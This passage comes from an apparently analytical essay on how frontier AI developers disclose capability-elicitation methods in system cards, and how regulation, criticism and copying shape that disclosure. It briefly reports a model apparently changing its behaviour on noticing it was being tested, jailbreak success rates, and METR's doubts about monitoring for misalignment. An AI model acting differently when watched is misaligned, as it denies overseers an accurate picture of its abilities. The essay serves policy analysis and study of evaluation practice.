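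| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | Yes, though OpenAI disputes its meaning | Alleged by the Midas Project | Attorney general's office declined to comment | OpenAI planned to clarify the framework's wording |
| Missing risk tiers | Yes, with qualifications | Alleged by the Midas Project | Only general monitoring of compliance | None in the September revisions to the Astra card |
| Deep Think update | Yes, but vague | Alleged by the Midas Project | None cited by Gallagher | Google mentioned extra tests and published a card for its next model |
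| Hugging Face break-in | Below the reporting threshold in SB 53 | Disclosed by OpenAI | Investigation and subpoena | OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules and asked for a stricter law |
| AI Office's requests | AI Act duties | No public complaint involved | Requests sent | Not public |

SB 53 has strengthened critics' complaints by letting them allege a legal violation when a developer breaks its own published framework. In August 2025, before the law, critics could only accuse xAI of breaking a promise. The company had published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model of that kind.

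Critics have also found gaps quickly. The February complaint was public five days after OpenAI published the card, and the September one eleven days after the Astra release.

Official action has been much slower, and a complaint alone may not be enough to trigger it. The attorney general's subpoena followed a break-in, not a dispute about wording. Any fine would also be small, since three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, or about 0.0004% of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher gives. OpenAI probably worries more about the threat of an investigation and bad publicity.

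A successful complaint might also lead a company only to rewrite its promise. In February, OpenAI said it would reword its framework to match what it had meant, which would bring the rule into line with its practice. If it does, critics will have one fewer promise to check. By August, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules anyway because of the Hugging Face incident, so any particular change would be hard to credit to the Midas Project.

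This process has hardly begun for elicitation. OpenAI has published a promise about how it elicits its models, and its system cards provide some of the evidence needed to check whether it keeps that promise, but neither Midas Project complaint relied on it. The promise is also vague, because OpenAI commits to "the best presently-available scaffolds" without naming any and doesn't set a minimum number of attempts or tokens.

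## Developers under different pressures, and other explanations

If regulation or public criticism caused fuller elicitation disclosure, the developers under the most pressure should have expanded their disclosure the most. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported with the elicitation requirement in Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code. It recorded specific methods for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and wrote "Not Mentioned" for the other five.

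Those three companies had signed the Code and four of the other five hadn't, which gives some support to the Code as an explanation. The evidence is limited, though, because the institute assessed only one model from each company, and four of the eight came out before the EU duties began on 2 August 2025.

| Release | Developer and model | Elicitation methods the institute recorded |
|---|---|---|
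| January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | None |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tasks, 50 retries in deception tests, time limits for AI research tasks, scaffolding, tools, multi-turn prompts |
| April 2025 | Meta, Llama 4 | None |
| July 2025 | xAI, Grok 4 | None |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Pass@12 on hacking, repeated runs in AI research tests, tools, custom training "where relevant" |
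| September 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits, pass@5 on virology, context resets, prompts revised after failures, tools, helpful-only versions |
| September 2025 | Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | None |

Developers gave elicitation details for one of the four models released before the duties took effect and two of the four released afterward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6 came out within days of each other, but Claude's developer disclosed about as much as any in the table and GLM's about as little. The amount disclosed seems to depend much more on the company than on the release date.

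Google's entry is the hardest to attribute to the Code. Gemini 2.5 Pro was released four months before the duties began, yet some of Google's details are very precise. On AI research tasks, Google used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both come to about 32 hours, so Google was comparing two ways of dividing the same total time.

### What the companies were like beforehand

Of the eight companies, the three that disclosed their methods are all among the four Code signatories. If three companies had disclosed at random, the chance of this would be C(4,3)/C(8,3) = 4/56, or about 7%. Disclosure matches the earlier adoption of safety frameworks more closely. The same three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were the only ones with frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the chance of a random three being exactly those is 1/56, or under 2%. By this measure, disclosure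 mostly reflects what a company was already doing before anyone required it.

However, this depends on how one counts xAI, and "Not Mentioned" seems too harsh. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI wrote that it removed safeguards when testing for dangerous abilities, and that it ran the Cybench hacking challenges in scaffolding with code execution, using the UK AI Security Institute's public testing software. Those details at least partly cover two of the eight checklist items.

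If xAI counts as a fourth discloser, the disclosers are exactly the four Code signatories, which would happen by chance one time in 70. A random four would include all three companies with early frameworks 5 times in 70, or one in 14. Counting xAI, which is arguable, therefore reverses the ranking and makes signing the Code a better explanation than having an early framework. The calculation also assumes that companies signed at random, which they didn't. Mistral, which wasn't among the eight, signed the whole Code, but the institute found nothing from it on elicitation in 2026.

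The next table sets out the pressures on each developer. The European Commission's list of signatories doesn't include Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

| Developer | Seoul | EU Code | SB 53 duties for large developers | Criticism of its reporting | Elicitation disclosure, early to mid 2025 | Elicitation disclosure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Yes | Unexplained thresholds and gap with METR | Detailed | Detailed, across several documents |
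| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Yes | Unexplained thresholds, no GPT-4.1 card | Pass@12, helpful-only results | Same main hacking metric, more on outside tests |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed | Yes | Late card, unnamed testers | Little in the first card, more in a later report | Separate sections on elicitation |
| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | Yes | No card for Grok 4 | None before August | Scaffolding and effort setting |
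| Meta | Signed | Declined | Yes | No test results for Llama 4 | None | Pass@1 to pass@30, long reports |
| Z.ai | Signed, as Zhipu.ai | No | Unclear | Low grades in rankings | None | None recorded by June |
| Alibaba | No | No | Unclear | Low grades in rankings | None | None recorded by June |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Not for R1 | Low grades in rankings | None | None recorded by June |

Only xAI and Meta went from publishing nothing about elicitation to publishing something, so they are the best cases for testing the rival causes.

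### xAI

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a catalogue page for the model. It published no card. Eight days later Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, drew attention to the omission in Fortune. Researchers at rival companies were already complaining. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that Google and OpenAI "at least do something" to assess safety before release and that xAI did not, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to suggest that the company ran no tests for dangerous abilities. Without a card, outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

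On 31 July, xAI announced that it would sign the Code's safety chapter. On 20 August, it published the Grok 4 card, 42 days after the model's release and 34 days after Nolan's article. The same day, xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework covering malicious use and loss of control.

Criticism seems the better explanation for the card. Critics had asked for one, whereas the Code doesn't require developers to publish system cards. Grok 4 was also on the market before August 2025, so under the AI Act xAI had until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. However, xAI wrote that it had evaluated the versions available to customers "including in the EU", which suggests that it was considering the EU's rules. xAI may have released the framework alongside the card because it had signed the Code, though it had also promised a framework at Seoul.

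Neither pressure explains the elicitation details, because the complaints about Grok 4 concerned a missing document, not scaffolding. The details were thin in any case. On a virology test, the version sold to developers scored 60% and the consumer web version 71%, and xAI didn't explain the difference. If the web version had a search tool or better prompts, the 60% underestimated what the model could do. Two weeks later, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* complained that the framework did very little to reduce risk.

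California's influence on xAI is easier to see. On 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) published a new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. According to a machine-generated summary on the Longterm Wiki, the framework defines catastrophic risk in the terms of the California law. But the first card xAI published under the law, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), gave less detail about elicitation than the August card. It no longer described the scaffolding for Cybench, where the model solved 53% of the challenges.

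xAI also tested Grok 4.20 for dangerous abilities in single-agent mode only, although customers could run it in a mode where several agents work together. If the agents did better as a team, xAI under-elicited the system it was selling. The Code requires signatories to match their elicitation to the way they expect people to use the model, so this is a reasonable complaint against a company that signed the safety chapter. There is a plain mistake in the card as well. xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than people on a set of genetic cloning problems, but its own table gives the model 67% and people 60%.

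The company then launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026 under its new trading name, SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was pitching the model at coding and office work. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, wrote that the launch came without a model card. SpaceXAI has published a *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, but if it came out after the launch, the company may have missed the deadline in SB 53. SpaceXAI also left the EU out of the launch, according to thenote.app's *Scoop*, a summary of the Axios story. A company that publishes a card only when it sells in Europe would be responding to EU regulation more than to California's, but two launches are far too few to establish that pattern.

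SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August, is much more informative. For its main hacking tests, SpaceXAI reported the scaffolding and the model's thinking effort, but not the number of attempts or any token limit. It switched off the safeguards for these tests because they "would otherwise mask the model's full capability". It also gave an unrestricted version to unnamed outside evaluators.

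The effort setting may be a weakness of the hacking tests. SpaceXAI ran them at "high", but Grok 4.6 has a higher setting, "xhigh", which the company used on several coding and engineering benchmarks. The higher setting raised the score on a circuit design benchmark from 53% to 60% and added about one point on three others, so the hacking scores might be several points too low or almost exactly right. SpaceXAI may have chosen "high" for a fair comparison with Grok 4.5, which had no higher setting. But readers worried about attackers want to know what the new model can do at its best.

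Grok 4.6 also scored lower than its predecessor on an open-ended test of finding the main mistake in a laboratory protocol, with 79.6% against 87.0%. This could be due to under-elicitation or chance. The percentages fit 86 and 94 correct answers out of 108, the number of questions in OpenAI's version of the test. With that many questions and one run per model, the standard error of the difference is about five points, so a gap of 7.4 points isn't very surprising. SpaceXAI didn't comment on the drop or report the number of runs.

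The card came out ten days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, which is consistent with EU regulation having prompted the fuller disclosure. SB 53 is a weaker explanation, since it already applied to the less detailed Grok 4.20 card. Judging by the card's layout, a commercial motive seems most likely to me. SpaceXAI wrote that the card's main purpose was to show where the model is most useful, and it named the scaffolding and effort setting for nearly every benchmark, from legal work to computer-aided design, and did the same for the hacking tests.

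SpaceXAI's later announcements concentrate on safeguards. The safety passage in its *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), published on 21 September, is about refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of refusing. SpaceXAI reported that the model let through 3.3% of risky hacking requests. As of 10 November, its successor, Grok 4.8, had only just entered reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

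### Meta

Meta is a clearer case because it refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the AI Act (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

In April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect, Meta announced a series of Safety & Preparedness Reports and promised that they would explain "how we tested our models, where our evaluations fell short", and how it had closed the gaps. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) followed on 28 April. Besides the pass@k results on Cybench, it includes a follow-up analysis in which Meta found "behavioral impact" in 3 of 20 evaluations, apparently because the model had recognised that it was being tested. Meta added that none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected its decision to launch.

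Meta kept reporting as it changed the product. In June, it published the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* on a mode that uses several agents and longer reasoning. It reran only the earlier tests most relevant to the extra reasoning. xAI didn't report on its multi-agent mode in this way, and the Midas Project had pressed Google about such reporting when Google updated Deep Think. For the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* in July, Meta adjusted its evaluations because outside developers could now build their own scaffolding around the model.

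The Code requires both of these practices, but Meta adopted them without signing it. This makes the same practices at Anthropic or Google weaker evidence of the Code's influence. A careful developer might adopt both simply because its customers now use the model in a new way.

SB 53 may explain why Meta began publishing test results, but not why it published so much. Meta had also started a new line of models after Llama 4, and a "Preparedness & Red Teaming" team was among the report's authors. New staff with different habits could have produced much the same report without the law.

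Meta has since released Muse Wonder, which it called its most capable model to date (*Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, 2026), and a small model, Muse Ember. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) plots Muse Ember's score on a general benchmark against its cost at each level of reasoning effort. Readers of hacking tests need this kind of chart, but Meta drew it to show that the model is good value.

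### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have faced the least regulatory pressure, and none of them had published anything on elicitation that the Future of Life Institute could find by June 2026. One would expect this whether regulation or criticism drives disclosure, because the three have also faced less criticism. The main critics of system cards have focused on American companies, while these three have mostly just received bad grades in rankings.

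Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and the other two developers didn't, yet all three have the same blank entry. Signing alone apparently made no difference to what Z.ai told the public about elicitation.

A developer may have tested its models even if its entry is blank. In a second table from November 2025, on outside testing, the Future of Life Institute reported Z.ai's survey answers. Z.ai said that it had worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body, on "general safety issues". It also said that it had given outside evaluators a helpful-only or base model with no limit on queries, and that they could publish their findings after release without its approval. As described, those terms are better than some American companies offer. Z.ai also mentioned outside tests of scheming and hacking, but readers still have no scores or methods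 for judging any of this work.

Some of the models also fall outside the rules altogether. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token of training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model on which it built R1, so the total is about

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3% of the computation that SB 53 sets as its threshold, and a third of the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 would have had to be very large to bring R1 up to either threshold. A rule with a computation threshold can therefore miss a capable model that was trained with relatively little computation.

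### When "it can't" stops being true

Capability growth is a competing explanation for changes in disclosure, alongside regulation and public criticism. Once four developers stopped arguing that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities and began to rely on safeguards, readers needed evidence about filters and security more than about token limits in biology tests.

Developers supplied that evidence unevenly. Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their filters were robust. Google DeepMind hadn't specified that it used classifiers, the programs that detect and block bad outputs. xAI wrote that it had "deployed filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked. All four had much the same reason to disclose, so the change of argument can't explain why two disclosed much more.

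The new argument still depends on elicitation. A test of safeguards has the same weakness as a test of abilities, because a red team that finds no way through may not have tried hard enough. SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.6 complied with 1% of its "long-horizon" jailbreaks, which stretch over many turns. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts vary and aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. Readers still need to know how many attacks the testers tried, how long they spent and how skilled they were, much as they do for tests of abilities.

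SpaceXAI has also partly returned to arguing that its model lacks dangerous abilities. In August 2025, xAI wrote that Grok 4's biological abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines" and pointed to its filters. A year later it wrote that Grok 4.6 was below its safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, though Grok 4.6 scored 67% on the virology test, compared with 60% for Grok 4 on a text-only version. It didn't state the thresholds beside the results. Elicitation matters again because this argument depends on the tests bringing out the model's full abilities. SpaceXAI ran these tests at "high" effort as well.

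Growing ability can't be a sufficient cause of fuller disclosure, because Chinese models have also become much more capable. In SpaceXAI's own charts, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat Grok 4.6 on several coding benchmarks, including one of very long software tasks, where it scored 48% to Grok's 32%. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have shared in that progress without publishing more about elicitation. Growing ability does explain why companies that already disclose have shifted from reporting what the model can't do to reporting what the safeguards can stop.

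### Evaluators who see more than the public

Some outside evaluators can affect a system card in ways newspaper critics can't, because they see the tests before the developer publishes the results. Their influence depends on their access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that evaluators often have only days and usually can't examine the model's internals. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

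The companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute suggest that the length of evaluators' access varied widely. OpenAI's longest period of continuous access was two to three weeks, and Google DeepMind's was three to five. xAI claimed more than five weeks, with a helpful-only version. xAI's claimed access exceeds the Code's example of 20 business days, while OpenAI's falls short of it. But xAI, unlike OpenAI, didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them to confirm the claim.

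The Code requires "appropriate" access, which leaves the level rather open. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and fine-tune it. More access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. It also takes staff time and increases the risk of leaks, though Charnock and colleagues think ordinary precautions from other industries would deal with most of that.

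The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models is the clearest case of evaluators changing a disclosure before publication. OpenAI released these models for anyone to download in August 2025. It couldn't take them back afterward, so before release it trained a version to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. It showed a draft of the method to METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. According to the model card, they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent.

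Several of these changes were about elicitation. OpenAI tried stronger scaffolding, reported more on refusals and explained its assumptions about attackers' resources. It turned down a request to keep the best of several answers in every test because it expected little gain. OpenAI itself reported the number of requests, the number it accepted and its reasons for refusing some of the rest. No developer has provided a similar record for the public criticism in 2025. But OpenAI chose the reviewers and asked for their advice, which may matter as much as whether the advice was right, and some of the 11 changes were only clarifications.

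In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, in which Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

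METR's agreement depends on a claim about what the models can't do, which is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. In biology, developers could stop making such claims once they could rely on safeguards instead. METR didn't think Anthropic could yet rely on its safeguards in this way for misalignment. METR reviewed a report that Anthropic had already written, so any effect on disclosure would appear in the next one.

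In its report of 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, disclosed the test conditions itself. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute explained that the safeguards were off, that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. It also gave the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, $168. Because the models succeeded, the important conditions were the ones that made the task easier, whereas a reader interpreting a failure needs to know what help the model lacked.

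OpenAI had already given Astra its highest hacking rating, and the institute's result supported that rating for both models, so it gave OpenAI no reason to correct its conclusion. Readers also got a second, independent account of the conditions behind a result. Few developers' own hacking tests have one.

### Copying

Developers read each other's cards and appear to copy from them. xAI tested Grok 4 with a persuasion test from OpenAI and a flattery test from Anthropic, and it built its automated alignment audit for Grok 4.20 on Anthropic's Petri 2.0. Meta's "Safety & Preparedness" resembles the name of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and its Advanced AI Scaling Framework resembles Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Similar names are weak evidence of copying, but the shared tests show that ideas about evaluation spread without a regulator.

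Competition also gives companies a practical reason to copy the reporting. When SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.6 with its rivals on CyberGym, it took their scores from their own system cards and used results without safeguards where it could find them, because refusals would have understated the rivals' abilities. Such comparisons are fair only if every company reports which safeguards were on. Once one developer publishes a score measured without safeguards, others have a reason to do the same, because a competitor may otherwise cite a lower score for their models.

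This explanation fits some items better than others. Companies have copied benchmarks, helpful-only testing and the naming of scaffolding, which all help make scores comparable. Few have copied Google's report of how it divided 32 hours between runs, or Anthropic's chart of success against the number of attempts. Perhaps these take more work to produce, or perhaps customers don't ask for them.

Copying also seems limited to a fairly small group of developers. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined how 13 organisations report on their models' effects after release. It found that leading organisations were working out what to share and how, while the rest often lagged. For instance, the leaders had made moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, while the others had made limited progress. Post-release reporting is a different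 subject from elicitation, but the pattern is similar. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards are public, so DeepSeek or Alibaba could have copied their format at any time since 2024 without waiting for a law.
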